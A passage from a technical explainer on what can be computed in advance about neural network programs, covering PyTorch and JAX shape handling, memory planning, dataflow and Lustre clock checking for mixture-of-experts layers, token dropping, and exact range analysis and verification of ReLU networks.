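That value decides which branch the trace follows. Suppose the program contains `if x.shape[0] > 4`, which tests the number of rows, and the example has ten. Tracing follows the "true" branch and records the condition n > 4, called a *guard*. The developer must declare which sizes future inputs may have, and the export fails if the declaration allows a size that violates the guard. The PyTorch 2.5 source code allows only simple declared relations between sizes, so a developer may define one size as 2n + 1, but not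 as n² or as the product of two sizes.

`torch.export` stops with an error when a branch depends on a tensor's values, as in `if x.sum() > 0`, because the fake tensor has no values to sum. The developer can rewrite the branch with `torch.cond`, an explicit conditional, and PyTorch then traces both sides and puts both into the graph. PyTorch's *Control Flow* (2023), updated in February 2026, still classes `torch.cond` as a prototype. `torch.cond` requires both branches to return tensors of the same shape and type, so later shapes don't depend on which branch runs, although the operation count may.

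The size of `nonzero`'s output depends on the data, so PyTorch represents it during tracing as a symbol without an example value. PyTorch's *Backed vs Unbacked Symints* (2025) explains that such a symbol can't determine which branch to follow. A developer who expects at least one nonzero entry can add `torch._check(nz.shape[0] > 0)`. Tracing then continues as though the condition held, and the exported program tests it right after `nonzero` during each run. This doesn't prove the condition in advance, but an input that violates it causes an error instead of a wrong result.

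`torch.compile`, which speeds up a program without exporting it, makes a *graph break* where the program branches on data or converts a tensor entry into an ordinary Python number. It compiles the operations before and after the break separately, and Python runs the part between them. PyTorch's *Common Graph Breaks* (2025) recommends avoiding such operations or using `torch.cond`. The program still works, but no single graph describes it. The setting `fullgraph=True` turns every break into an error, which is useful to anyone who needs one graph to analyse. `torch.export` doesn't allow graph breaks, because an exported model must run without Python.

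### Fixed shapes in JAX and XLA

JAX also traces programs, then passes the resulting graph to a compiler called XLA. Collins and colleagues write that XLA compiles for concrete sizes and recompiles whenever a shape changes. According to JAX's documentation, `nonzero` therefore doesn't work in compiled code unless the programmer fixes the output size in advance. If there are fewer nonzero entries than that, JAX pads the list of positions, and if there are more, it drops the last ones. For [7, 0, 4, 9] and a size of two, it drops the position of the 9. Only a size of n, the number of entries in the input, is safe for every input, and later operations then always process n entries, including any padding.

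A program can often avoid the variable size. For example, r-xla, a project that brings XLA to the language R, recommends averaging the positive entries of a list by replacing the others with zero, adding everything up, and dividing by the number of positive entries. For [3, −1, 8], this gives 11/2 = 5.5. Every tensor keeps a fixed shape, and only its values depend on the data.

Some hardware requires fixed shapes. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that Apple's compiler for this chip can enforce affine constraints on symbolic sizes, but that developers who compile for the chip directly can't use this feature. They must pad every text to one maximum length, prepare programs for a few lengths and use the nearest, or recompile for each length. Padding a 100-token text to 1,000 tokens makes each n × n attention product a hundred times larger.

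### What symbolic shapes save

Niu and colleagues applied the symbolic approach on a phone with a system called SoD². It infers shapes both forwards and backwards through the graph, since the required shape of an output can reveal the shape of an input. It then uses the inferred shapes to merge operations and plan memory. In April 2024 they reported tests on ten models with varying input sizes, varying control flow or both. On a Samsung Galaxy S21, SoD² used 27% to 88% less memory for intermediate results than existing frameworks and ran 1.7 to 3.9 times as fast.

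The 88% memory saving overstates the benefit of shape analysis, because the framework used for comparison ran as a separate Android application, which raised its memory use. The 27% saving is relative to MNN, which used the least memory of the other frameworks. SoD² was faster partly because it ran only the branches it needed, while the other frameworks ran every branch and discarded the unwanted results. When Niu and colleagues made SoD² run every branch on four models, it was still 1.5 to 2 times as fast as MNN on the phone's CPU.

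Not planning for variable sizes can cause long delays. MNN prepares a model again whenever the input shape changes. For one object detector on a phone's graphics processor, this preparation took about 32 seconds, nearly all of it for allocating memory, while processing the image took 0.1 seconds.

### The memory of a layout is easy to compute, the best layout is not

Once a compiler has chosen an execution order, it can work out each tensor's *lifetime*, from the operation that writes it to the last one that reads it. Two tensors can share memory if their lifetimes don't overlap. *te-comp* (2026), a compiler for the tiny processors in household devices, uses these lifetimes to give every tensor a fixed place in a single array before the model runs. The model then needs working memory exactly equal to the array's size plus a fixed working area, and the finished program contains no memory allocator.

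Finding a good layout is harder. Suppose a run holds tensors A (4 MB) and B (2 MB) in its first step, then drops A and holds B and C (5 MB) in its second. A planner that places tensors in order of appearance puts A at 0–4 MB and B at 4–6 MB. The gap left by A is too small for C, so C goes at 6–11 MB and the run needs 11 MB. If B is placed at 5–7 MB instead, A can occupy 0–4 MB and C can later occupy 0–5 MB, so the run needs only 7 MB. No layout can use less memory, because the second step holds B and C together and they total 7 MB. *te-comp* places the largest tensors first, each at the lowest free position, which produces the 7 MB layout.

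No simple rule always finds the best memory layout. Suppose a tensor in the middle of memory leaves a gap of 50 MB on each side, and five tensors of 27, 24, 19, 17 and 13 MB must fit in those gaps at the same time. They add up to 100 MB, but no group of them adds up to 50, so they don't fit. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete, and a memory planner may have to solve many versions of this problem at once. Checking a proposed layout is quick, since it only requires confirming that no two tensors overlap and finding the highest address in use.

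*Memory Planning for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats finding the best memory layout as an optimisation problem with integer and real variables. A solver's layout is provably optimal, but the problem is intractable in general, and simpler rules usually do well. Niu and colleagues compared two such rules with an exhaustive search on one image classifier. SoD²'s layout needed 1.05 times the optimal memory, and MNN's needed 1.16 times.

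Peak memory also depends on the execution order. Suppose each of two branches in a graph produces a 10 MB tensor and reduces it to 1 MB. If the program finishes one branch before starting the other, it never holds more than 12 MB of these tensors. If it produces both large tensors first, it needs 21 MB. Finding the order that needs the least memory is also NP-complete, according to Niu and colleagues, so SoD² divides the graph into small pieces and searches each one separately.

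### Where the counts stop

An exact operation count does not give an exact running time. Collins and colleagues ran a standard collection of image models on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. On the same models, code compiled for fixed shapes was on average 1.10 times as fast as PyTorch running one operation at a time, but code compiled for variable shapes was only 0.92 times as fast. One reason is that the variable-shape code had to calculate memory addresses with slow integer divisions, which a compiler can simplify in advance when shapes are fixed. However, the variable-shape code needed only one compilation for all shapes.

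Actual memory use can also differ from the sum of the tensor sizes. A general-purpose allocator may round requests up, keep memory that the program has released, or leave gaps too small to reuse. Library routines for matrix multiplication may need temporary space that doesn't appear in the graph, and Collins and colleagues' software requests this amount only at launch, once it has the shapes. An exact total requires control over both the allocator and the library routines, as on *te-comp*'s small processors.

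For a language model, the largest uncertainty is often the length of the text. Each token in the 32-layer example takes exactly 512 KiB, but the graph for one token doesn't determine how many tokens the model will generate. A developer can set a limit and plan for the worst case. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a server must have 2,000 MiB available for each text, although a text that ends after 50 tokens uses only 25 MiB.

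## What can still be proved when data decide which part of a network runs?

Before a run, an engineer may not know how long the text will be or which parts of the network will run. In many current language models, most layers contain several feedforward networks, called *experts*, and a small trained *router*, or gate, picks one or a few of them for each token. This design, called a *mixture of experts*, is an example of learned control flow, in which a trained model chooses what runs next. Nobody can list the operations of such a run in advance, but an engineer can still prove that no operation will wait forever for an input, or that no queue of data will grow without limit. How much the engineer can prove depends on how freely the data can determine which operations run.

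### Fixed rates

In 1987, Edward Lee and David Messerschmitt described *synchronous dataflow*, in which operations pass items to each other through queues. Each execution of an operation, called a *firing*, takes a fixed number of items from every incoming queue and puts a fixed number on every outgoing one. These numbers never depend on the items' values.

Suppose A adds 2 items to a queue each time it fires and B removes 3. If A fires a times and B fires b times, the queue returns to its original length only if 2a = 3b. The smallest positive solution of this *balance equation* is a = 3 and b = 2. If the queue starts empty and the firing order is A, A, B, A, B, it holds 2, 4, 1, 3 and finally 0 items. The same five firings can therefore repeat forever with a queue that has room for only four items.

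Some graphs have no such solution. Suppose a second queue also runs from A to B, with each firing of A adding one item and each firing of B removing one. This queue requires a = b, which is compatible with 2a = 3b only if neither operation fires. Each round of three firings of A and two of B leaves one more item on the second queue, so 1,000 rounds leave 1,000 items. No other order of firings can run the graph forever in finite memory either.

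A balanced graph can still deadlock, with every operation waiting for another. Suppose B also sends items back to A, 3 per firing, and A needs 2 of them each time. The balance equation for this queue is again 2a = 3b. If the return queue starts with three items, A fires once and leaves one. Neither operation can then fire, because A needs two items and B has received only two of the three it needs. If the return queue starts with four, the five-firing schedule works and ends with four items on that queue. A compiler can determine whether the graph will deadlock by simulating one round and counting items.

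Even when memory use and deadlock can be analysed exactly, timing may not be, because a firing may take longer on some inputs than on others. De Groote (2016) explains that assuming the worst case for each component guarantees the timing of the whole system, but may lead to larger buffers and faster hardware than the system needs. Some graphs remain easy to analyse even when their rates change. Alizadeh Ara (2018) lists such variants, including cyclo-static dataflow, where the rates follow a repeating pattern, and a version in which a finite-state machine switches between several sets of rates.

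### Switches that depend on data

*Boolean dataflow*, which Joseph Buck studied in his 1993 doctoral thesis, adds branches to these graphs. Its *switch* works like TensorFlow's Switch, with a true-or-false control item for each data item, but the path not taken receives nothing instead of a "dead" value. A *select* operation later rejoins the paths, taking each item from the path indicated by its own control item. The balance equations now contain the unknown proportions of control items that are true, p for the switch and q for the select. Over 1,000 firings of each, the switch sends 1,000p items down the "true" path and the select removes 1,000q items from it, so balance requires p = q.

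In an ordinary if-else, the same stream of control items feeds both operations, so p and q are equal whatever the data are, and the graph needs only a small buffer. When two separate calculations produce the control items, the compiler would have to work out the values of those items.

No algorithm can decide for every graph whether it runs in finite memory. With switches and feedback queues, a programmer can build a graph that simulates any program P, one step per round. Suppose the graph also adds an item to an extra queue after each step, and nothing ever removes these items. The queue then stops growing only if P halts, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a graph runs in finite memory would solve the halting problem. The graph also stops firing if and only if P halts, so no algorithm can always detect deadlock either. According to *Clocks in Kahn Process Networks*, general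 questions of this kind are also undecidable for Kahn process networks, in which programs communicate through unlimited queues and wait whenever a queue they read is empty.

TensorFlow's early conditional operators were enough for branches but not for loops, because in a loop one operation fires many times and values from different iterations could mix. Kostopoulou, Charalambidis and Rondogiannis (2024) describe the remedy in *Recursive Function Definitions in Static Dataflow Graphs and their Implementation in TensorFlow*. Each value carries a tag, a list of loop counters, and an operation fires only when all its inputs have the same tag. Inside two nested loops, the tag [2, 3] means the inner loop has run twice and the outer loop three times.

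TensorFlow instead handled functions that call themselves by adding new nodes to the graph during the run. Kostopoulou and colleagues avoided this by using tags that record which call a value belongs to, so one fixed graph can compute the factorial of any number. The graph is finite and known in advance, but how many times its nodes fire still depends on the input.

TensorFlow's developers proposed patterns for building sound graphs, but these didn't provide a general check. Gaudelier, Cohen and Potop Butucaru (2026) write in *Relaxed activation analysis of dataflow networks* that mistakes in such graphs could lead to unspecified behaviour or silent errors. They propose a check based on an older language for control software.

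### Lustre's clocks

That language is Lustre, which dates from the 1980s. A Lustre program runs in cycles, and in each cycle a variable has either one value or none. A variable's *clock* is the condition under which it has a value. The operation `x when c` keeps the value of x if c is true and otherwise produces nothing. The operation `merge c y z` takes y if c is true and z if c is false.

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
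|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| `c` | true | false | true | false |
| `x when c` | 4 | – | 5 | – |
| `merge c (x when c) 0` | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a program computes `x + (x when c)`. In cycle 2, the addition has a 7 on the left and nothing on the right. If it kept the 7 in a queue until the next item arrived on the right, it would add the 7 to the 5 from cycle 3, and the queue would grow by one item each time c was false. Lustre's compiler rejects the program because both inputs to an addition must have the same clock. Here x has the *base clock*, written ".", meaning it has a value in every cycle, while `x when c` has the clock ". on c".

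These rules form a *clock calculus*, which resembles the type checks in other languages that stop a program from adding a number to a piece of text. If a program passes, no cycle can deadlock or leave unused values behind, whatever the value of c. Gaudelier and colleagues assume that library functions such as convolutions always finish and have no side effects.

The calculus avoids undecidable questions by comparing conditions without calculating their values, so it rejects some harmless programs. For example, if a program defines both c and d as w > 0, then `x when c` and `x when d` always exist in the same cycles, but the calculus treats their clocks as different. Lustre also limits conditions to Boolean variables and their negations. If conditions could combine these arbitrarily with "and" and "or", comparing two conditions would involve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

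Other languages set different limits on which streams a program may combine. Cohen, Mandel and colleagues describe a relaxation called n-synchrony, which allows a program to combine two streams if a finite buffer can synchronise them. If one stream has a value in every odd cycle and the other in every even cycle, a one-item buffer is enough. But Gaudelier and colleagues point out that n-synchrony only handles periodic control, and a router's choices don't follow a fixed period. The Signal family of languages instead uses specialised solvers, which can compare more conditions but are less simple than type checking.

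### A layer with two experts

A mixture of experts is easy to write in this style. In simplified notation, a layer with two experts is

```
w1, w2 = gate(x)
c1 = (w1 ≠ 0)
c2 = (w2 ≠ 0)
y1 = expert1(x when c1)
y2 = expert2(x when c2)
y  = w1 * (merge c1 y1 0) + w2 * (merge c2 y2 0)
```

The gate gives each expert a weight, and an expert runs only if its weight isn't zero. *Bidirectional Reactive Programming for Machine Learning* (Potop Butucaru, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives a version with three experts. Suppose the gate returns w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. Then c2 is false, `x when c2` has no value, and expert 2 doesn't run. The program can't add y1 and y2 directly because they can exist in different cycles, so the two `merge` operations fill the gaps with zeros, which puts both terms on the base clock. The layer therefore always produces an output, and later layers don't depend on which expert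 produced it.

If the gate always gave one expert a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, the shorter `merge c1 y1 y2` would give the same result, and y1 and y2 could share memory because they would never exist in the same cycle. The clock calculus rejects this version because it requires y2 to exist exactly when c1 is false, but the clock of y2 is ". on c2". Nothing in the graph shows that c2 is always the opposite of c1, because this depends on the numbers the gate produces.

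### Why the old rules rejected training

Training a network requires a second pass through the graph in reverse order, called *backpropagation*. For each value in the forward pass, this second pass computes an error value, which indicates how a change to that value would affect the result. Gaudelier and colleagues add a true-or-false input `train` to the two-expert layer. In cycles where `train` is true, the program both produces an output and trains.

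To update expert 1, the program needs the expert's input x and the error of its output, dy1, in the same cycle. The layer selects x by c1 before passing it to the expert, and the expert then selects it by `train`. The error dy1 takes the opposite route, because errors exist only during training. The program selects it by `train` first and then by c1. The resulting clocks are

```
. on c1 on (train when c1)
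. on train on (c1 when train)
```

The inner `when` is necessary because each condition must be present exactly when the conditions before it hold, but `train` alone is present in every cycle. Both clocks describe the cycles in which c1 and `train` are both true. But under Lustre's old rules, the compiler gave `train when c1` its own name and ignored its definition, so it treated the two clocks as unrelated and rejected the program.

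Gaudelier and colleagues write that backpropagation systematically causes this problem. Programmers could avoid it by filling the gaps in dy1 with a default value and moving dy1 to the base clock. But this makes scheduling less efficient and forces them to change parts of the program that should be independent.

The new rules keep the definition of each condition inside the clock and then ignore the order of the tests. Both clocks above reduce to the base clock with the set of conditions {c1, train}, so they are equivalent. The order matters only when a condition isn't available in every cycle. If a program computes b only when a is true, it must test a before b, because in some cycles b doesn't exist. The new rules still reject programs that test b first.

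The checker goes through the program once. When two clocks must agree, it accepts them if they are equivalent. If one is still completely unknown, it replaces that clock with the other, and otherwise it reports an error. Gaudelier and colleagues prove that this procedure finds suitable clocks whenever the rules permit any, and that these are the most general ones. The procedure is complete only relative to the rules, not to the program's behaviour, so two variables c and d that are both defined as w > 0 still get different clocks. They implemented the rules in a prototype compiler that handles training and mixtures of experts, but left demonstrations on real-world applications to future work.

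### A thousand tokens and eight experts

A chip usually processes many tokens at once, and the router makes a separate choice for each. In a traditional mixture of experts, each transformer block (one attention step and the feedforward step after it) has a single router (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, *MixtureKit*, 2025). Suppose this router receives 1,000 tokens and sends each to one of eight experts of equal size.

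Some facts about this layer hold whatever the router does. If each expert multiplies a token's vector by two tables of 4,096 × 16,384 numbers, it performs about 134 million multiply-adds per token. The router sends each token to exactly one expert, so the experts perform about 134 billion in total. All eight experts must be in memory, because the router could choose any of them. At two bytes per number, their tables take exactly 2 GiB, although each token uses only an eighth of them.

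How the work is divided depends on the data. The average load is 125 tokens per expert, but one expert could receive all 1,000. This can happen in many current models, where a token's position affects only the queries and keys, if a text repeats a single word 1,000 times with no special token at the start. All the tokens begin with the same vector and therefore have the same value vector. Attention averages these identical value vectors, so its output is the same for every token whatever the attention weights are. In exact arithmetic, the tokens therefore stay identical through every layer, and each router sends them all to one expert.

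If each expert runs on its own chip, eight chips need 1,000 slots each, or 8,000 slots for 1,000 tokens. A common way to avoid this is a *capacity factor*, which limits each expert to a fixed multiple of the average load. With a factor of 1.25, each expert gets 1.25 × 125 = 156.25 slots, rounded up to 157. The layer then always processes 1,256 slots, some possibly empty, so all shapes are fixed before the run, as XLA requires.

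If the router sends an expert more tokens than it has slots for, the expert *drops* the extra tokens, meaning it doesn't process them. A transformer normally adds each layer's result to the vector that went in, so a dropped token's vector passes to the next layer unchanged. If one expert receives 300 tokens and the other seven receive 100 each, the layer drops 143 tokens even though those seven have 399 empty slots in total. With the repeated word, it drops 843.

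If each token chose its expert at random, independently of the others, all eight experts would stay within their limits about 99% of the time. Real choices are not independent, because tokens from similar texts tend to go to the same experts. Developers often add a training penalty that encourages equal loads, which can make dropped tokens rare but doesn't guarantee that a particular text will lose none.

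A capacity limit also adds dependences between tokens. Without a limit, a router's choice for a token depends only on that token's vector, but with one, whether token 900 reaches its expert can depend on how many of the first 899 tokens went there. If a server processes several users' texts together, one user's text can affect another user's result.

Other methods drop no tokens. The software can sort the tokens by expert and process eight groups of different sizes. MegaBlocks, published in 2022, does this with matrix operations that work on blocks of 128 rows. Rounding each group up to a multiple of 128 gives between 1,024 and 1,920 rows in total. The upper limit is far below 8,000 because the eight groups always add up to 1,000 tokens. But this saving applies when the groups share one memory. If the experts are on separate chips, any one of them may still need room for all 1,000 tokens.

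| Method | Rows processed | Tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 slots per expert | 8,000 | 0 |
| 157 slots per expert | 1,256 | 0 to 843 |
| Groups rounded up to blocks of 128 | 1,024 to 1,920 | 0 |

The experts can also choose the tokens. If each expert takes the 125 tokens with the highest scores for it, every load is exactly 125. However, some tokens may then get several experts and others none. Which experts a token gets also depends on later tokens, which don't exist yet when a model is generating text.

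Large models have tended to move away from dropping tokens. DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in most layers, and its developers reported that it drops no tokens in training or use. They adjusted the router during training to keep the loads similar, and spread the busiest experts over additional chips when running the model. These measures make very uneven loads less likely but don't change the worst case.

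### Early exit

With *early exit*, the input determines how many layers run. After each layer, a small classifier produces a prediction and a confidence score, and the network stops if the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. A network with 32 layers therefore runs between 1 and 32 of them. An engineer can calculate in advance how much computation each exit requires, so the worst case is known exactly, but the average depends on the inputs.

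Lustre's old rules are enough for this design. If e1 means that the network stops after layer 1, and e2 means that it stops after layer 2, then layer 3 has the clock ". on not e1 on not e2". The order of the tests can't change, because e2 exists only if layer 2 has run.

In a language model, an early exit also affects later tokens. Suppose token 5 exits after layer 10 and token 6 continues to layer 20. In layer 11, token 6 should attend to token 5, but token 5 has no key or value there. One remedy is to compute the missing keys and values from token 5's output at layer 10. This adds a fixed number of multiplications for each skipped layer, so an early exit saves only part of the computation in those layers.

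Early exit is less common than mixtures of experts in large language models because texts that a server processes together may leave at different layers, which makes it harder to keep the hardware busy. But early exit is easier to analyse than a design that repeats the same layers until a learned test stops it. The number of layers limits the length of an early-exit run, while a run of the repeating design may have no limit.

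### Whether a branch can ever run

A graph can show the exact condition under which an expert runs, but not whether any input meets that condition. Suppose an expert's weight is w = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The graph shows that the expert runs if and only if w ≠ 0. Since x₁ + x₂ is never more than 2, w is always zero and the expert never runs. If the constant is 1.5 instead of 3, the expert runs when both inputs are 1. The two networks have the same operations, edges, shapes and clocks, so an analysis based only on these cannot distinguish them.

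Learned control flow differs from most hand-written branches in what its conditions depend on. A condition such as "the input has more than four rows" refers to one known quantity, and the guard that PyTorch records for it is easy to check. A learned gate has an equally short condition in the graph, w ≠ 0, but w depends on every trained constant in the layers before it. Each training step changes these constants, so it can make a branch reachable or unreachable without changing the graph.

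For many purposes, an engineer can treat every branch as possible. This over-approximation is sound, and when checking for deadlock or sizing a buffer, it leads at worst to unnecessary caution or wasted memory. It is less useful for finding experts that never run and can be removed. Developers who shrink a model by removing or merging experts usually choose them by measuring the model on sample texts. An expert that was never used on the samples could still be needed for an unusual text.

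The number of combinations also grows quickly. A router that picks 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible choices. In a model with 32 layers that each have such a router, a token has 28^32 nominal paths, or about 2 × 10^46. MixtureKit also supports a method with separate routers for individual parts of a block. With three routers in each of 32 blocks, each picking 2 of 8 experts, there would be 28^96 nominal paths, or about 10^139.

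The share of these paths that can occur is unknown, but counting the possible texts gives an upper limit for short ones. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no capacity limit and no random choices. A token's path then depends only on the text up to and including that token. There are 50,000^9, or about 2 × 10^42, possible texts of nine tokens, so the ninth token can take at most about one in 10,000 of the 2 × 10^46 paths. There are more ten-token texts than paths, so counting gives no such limit for the tenth token.

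To find which experts a learned router can select, an analysis must first determine which vectors the earlier layers can produce. A router in layer 20 might choose an expert for some vector, but that expert is reachable only if some input to the model makes the first 19 layers produce such a vector. If a fixed table assigned each vocabulary entry to its experts instead, there would be at most one path per entry, or 50,000 in total, for texts of any length, and a program could list them all.

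## Can all possible outputs of a fixed ReLU network be computed exactly?

Whether a branch can ever run depends on the set of values that the layers before it can produce. For a ReLU network with fixed weights, a computer can work out this set exactly if the allowed inputs form a polyhedron and the arithmetic uses real numbers. The set is a finite union of polyhedra, but there can be far too many to list, so practical methods try to split the problem into only as many pieces as they need to answer the question.

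### A network with three pieces

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 2, has three affine pieces because one ReLU switches on at x = 0 and the other at x = 1.

| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | x |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

The exact range is therefore [0, 1]. Only three of the two ReLUs' four on-or-off patterns can occur, because the fourth would require x to be both below 0 and above 1.

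Interval arithmetic gives a range of [0, 2] for ReLU(x) and [0, 1] for ReLU(x − 1), and therefore [−1, 2] for their difference. This range is sound but three times as wide as the exact range. For example, the difference could equal 2 only if x were 2 in the first ReLU and at most 1 in the second.

### Why the outputs always form polyhedra

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs and layers. Suppose the vectors that enter a layer fill a polyhedron. The affine step Wx + b turns it into another polyhedron. The points where a given neuron's value is zero form a flat boundary that divides this polyhedron into at most two parts. Since the ReLU is affine on each side of zero, it turns each part into another polyhedron. After this has been done for every neuron, the layer's outputs fill finitely many polyhedra, and the same steps apply to each of them in the next layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur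 (2019) point out in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* that convolutions and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each group) are also piecewise affine.

*Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (Goubault, Palumby and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The affine step computes h₁ = x₁ − x₂ − 1 and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) fill a square with corners at (−1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (−3, 1). The ReLUs leave the part with positive h₁ unchanged, which is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). They flatten the rest onto the line segment from (0, 0) to (0, 3). The outputs therefore form the triangle plus a line segment from (0, 2) to (0, 3). No single convex polyhedron has this shape, because one that contains (1, 1) and (0, 3) must also contain their midpoint, (0.5, 2), which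 the network can't produce.

The number of pieces depends on the inputs as well as the neurons. One network in Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper has four ReLUs and so 16 possible patterns, but on the square of inputs they examine, one ReLU never switches on and the other three divide the square into six regions. The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft how to turn. It uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. The first layer has 2^50 (about 10^15) possible patterns, but its ReLUs make only 50 flat cuts, which can divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 regions. Each later layer can divide these regions further.

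### Searching for one bad input

Engineers often only need to know whether the network can produce a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an exact method for this in *Reluplex* (2017). It extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy affine equations and inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation and corrects them as it runs.

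Suppose we want to know whether f can reach 1.5. Let p and q be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so p − q must be at least 1.5. The search might start with x = 0, p = 1.5 and q = 0. Since p should equal ReLU(x), the algorithm raises x to 1.5, but then q should be 0.5. If q rises to 0.5, p must rise to 2, which requires x = 2 and therefore q = 1. Then p must rise to 2.5, which requires x = 2.5, and that is outside the allowed inputs.

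When repairs don't produce an answer, the algorithm splits a ReLU into two cases. If the ReLU that outputs q is off, x is at most 1, so p is at most 1 and q is 0. If it is on, p = x and q = x − 1, so p − q is exactly 1. In both cases p − q is below 1.5, which proves that no input reaches 1.5. In the worst case Reluplex has to split every ReLU, but many problems need far fewer splits.

A *mixed-integer encoding* leaves the cases to a general-purpose solver. Suppose an analysis has already established that a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Four inequalities then describe the output y, using a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

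```
y ≥ 0          y ≥ z
y ≤ U * d      y ≤ z - L * (1 - d)
```

If d is 0, the two inequalities on the left force y to be 0. If d is 1, the two on the right force y to equal z. The solver can therefore find the exact maximum of the network's output by searching over all the values of d.

If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a *linear program*, which means finding the largest or smallest value of an affine expression under affine inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but this relaxed version also allows some outputs the network cannot produce. For f it gives a range of [−1/3, 4/3], which is narrower than the interval result and is enough to prove that f never reaches 1.5.

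*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases only when such a bound is too loose. To prove that f never exceeds 1.2, it can split on the sign of x and compute new bounds for each half. If x is negative, both ReLUs are off and f is 0. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is just x, and the relaxed bounds for the other ReLU now give a range of [0, 1]. One split gives the exact range, although the network has three pieces. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine branch and bound with fast affine bounds computed on graphics processors.

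### Computing the whole set of outputs

Other methods compute every possible output. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that stores each piece as a *star set*, the set of all points Gx + c for which Ax ≤ b. An affine layer changes only G and c, and a split adds one inequality to Ax ≤ b. If x is the network's original input, the star set also shows which inputs lead to each output.

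Before processing a ReLU, the algorithm must check whether its input can take both positive and negative values, which may require solving linear programs for the input's lowest and highest values. Solving these takes up most of the running time, but a quickly computed over-approximation of the star set can avoid many of them. If the over-approximation contains only positive values for a neuron, so does the exact set, and the algorithm can skip the linear programs without losing exactness.

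Bak and colleagues compared several such filters on ACAS Xu. *Zonotopes* are affine images of boxes. *Octatopes* are more flexible and can also include constraints on the sum or difference of two variables. After each split, the algorithm can tighten the filter to fit the smaller set, but this requires solving additional linear programs. The table shows the number of linear programs solved for one network and one set of inputs.

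| Filter | To bound the neurons | To tighten the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotopes, not tightened | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotopes, tightened | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Octatopes, tightened | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

No filter could avoid 1,886 of the programs for bounding neurons, because the neurons they bound can take either sign. Octatopes came closest to that minimum, but the simplest filter needed the fewest programs in total, and Bak and colleagues acknowledge that octatopes don't yet make the computation faster overall. They also chose two ACAS Xu properties for which earlier work had shown that computing the exact range was practical, so the counts don't show that it would be practical for the other eight.

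### Lines and planes

The calculation is much easier if the inputs lie on a line. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur's ExactLine, also from 2019, stores only the points where the network changes from one affine piece to the next. For f, it starts with the endpoints −1 and 2, then adds 0 and 1, where a ReLU's input crosses zero. The outputs at these four points are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the network is affine between them. Later layers can add more points in the same way.

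One use is to check *integrated gradients*, a common method for estimating how much each input contributed to an output. It averages the network's slope along a line from a neutral input to the actual one, and software usually estimates this average from sampled points. As the input to f goes from −1 to 2, the slope is 0, 1 and 0 on three pieces of equal length, so the average is 1/3 and the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the change in output. Sampling the slope at the end of each of five equal steps instead gives 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and an estimate of 1.2. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to compute the true values for image classifiers and found that earlier sampling methods had relative errors of 25% to 45%.

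Sotoudeh and Thakur's *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* extends the approach to two-dimensional sets of inputs, and they later released it as a tool called SyReNN. For example, an engineer can fix every input to an ACAS Xu network except the two that give the other aircraft's position, and draw an exact map of the network's advice. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this takes seconds, while maps based on an earlier over-approximation were too imprecise to be much use. The map doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen plane.

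Even along a line of inputs, a ReLU network can have too many linear pieces to list. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies use only 40 ReLUs but have 2^20 pieces, more than a million. Ordinary networks usually have fewer pieces for their size. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in 2019 that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

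### Where the hardness comes from

No known method is fast on every ReLU network, because a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

If 1 means true and 0 means false, the term ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) is 1 when the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails and 0 when it holds. The network computes one such term for each condition and subtracts their sum from 1 to get its first output, which reaches 1 only if every condition holds. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms. The conditions have a solution if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the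 second at most 0, so a fast method for verifying ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This network has one hidden layer, but it needs a separate input for every variable. If the number of inputs is fixed, a network with one hidden layer is easier to analyse, because the number of regions grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons.

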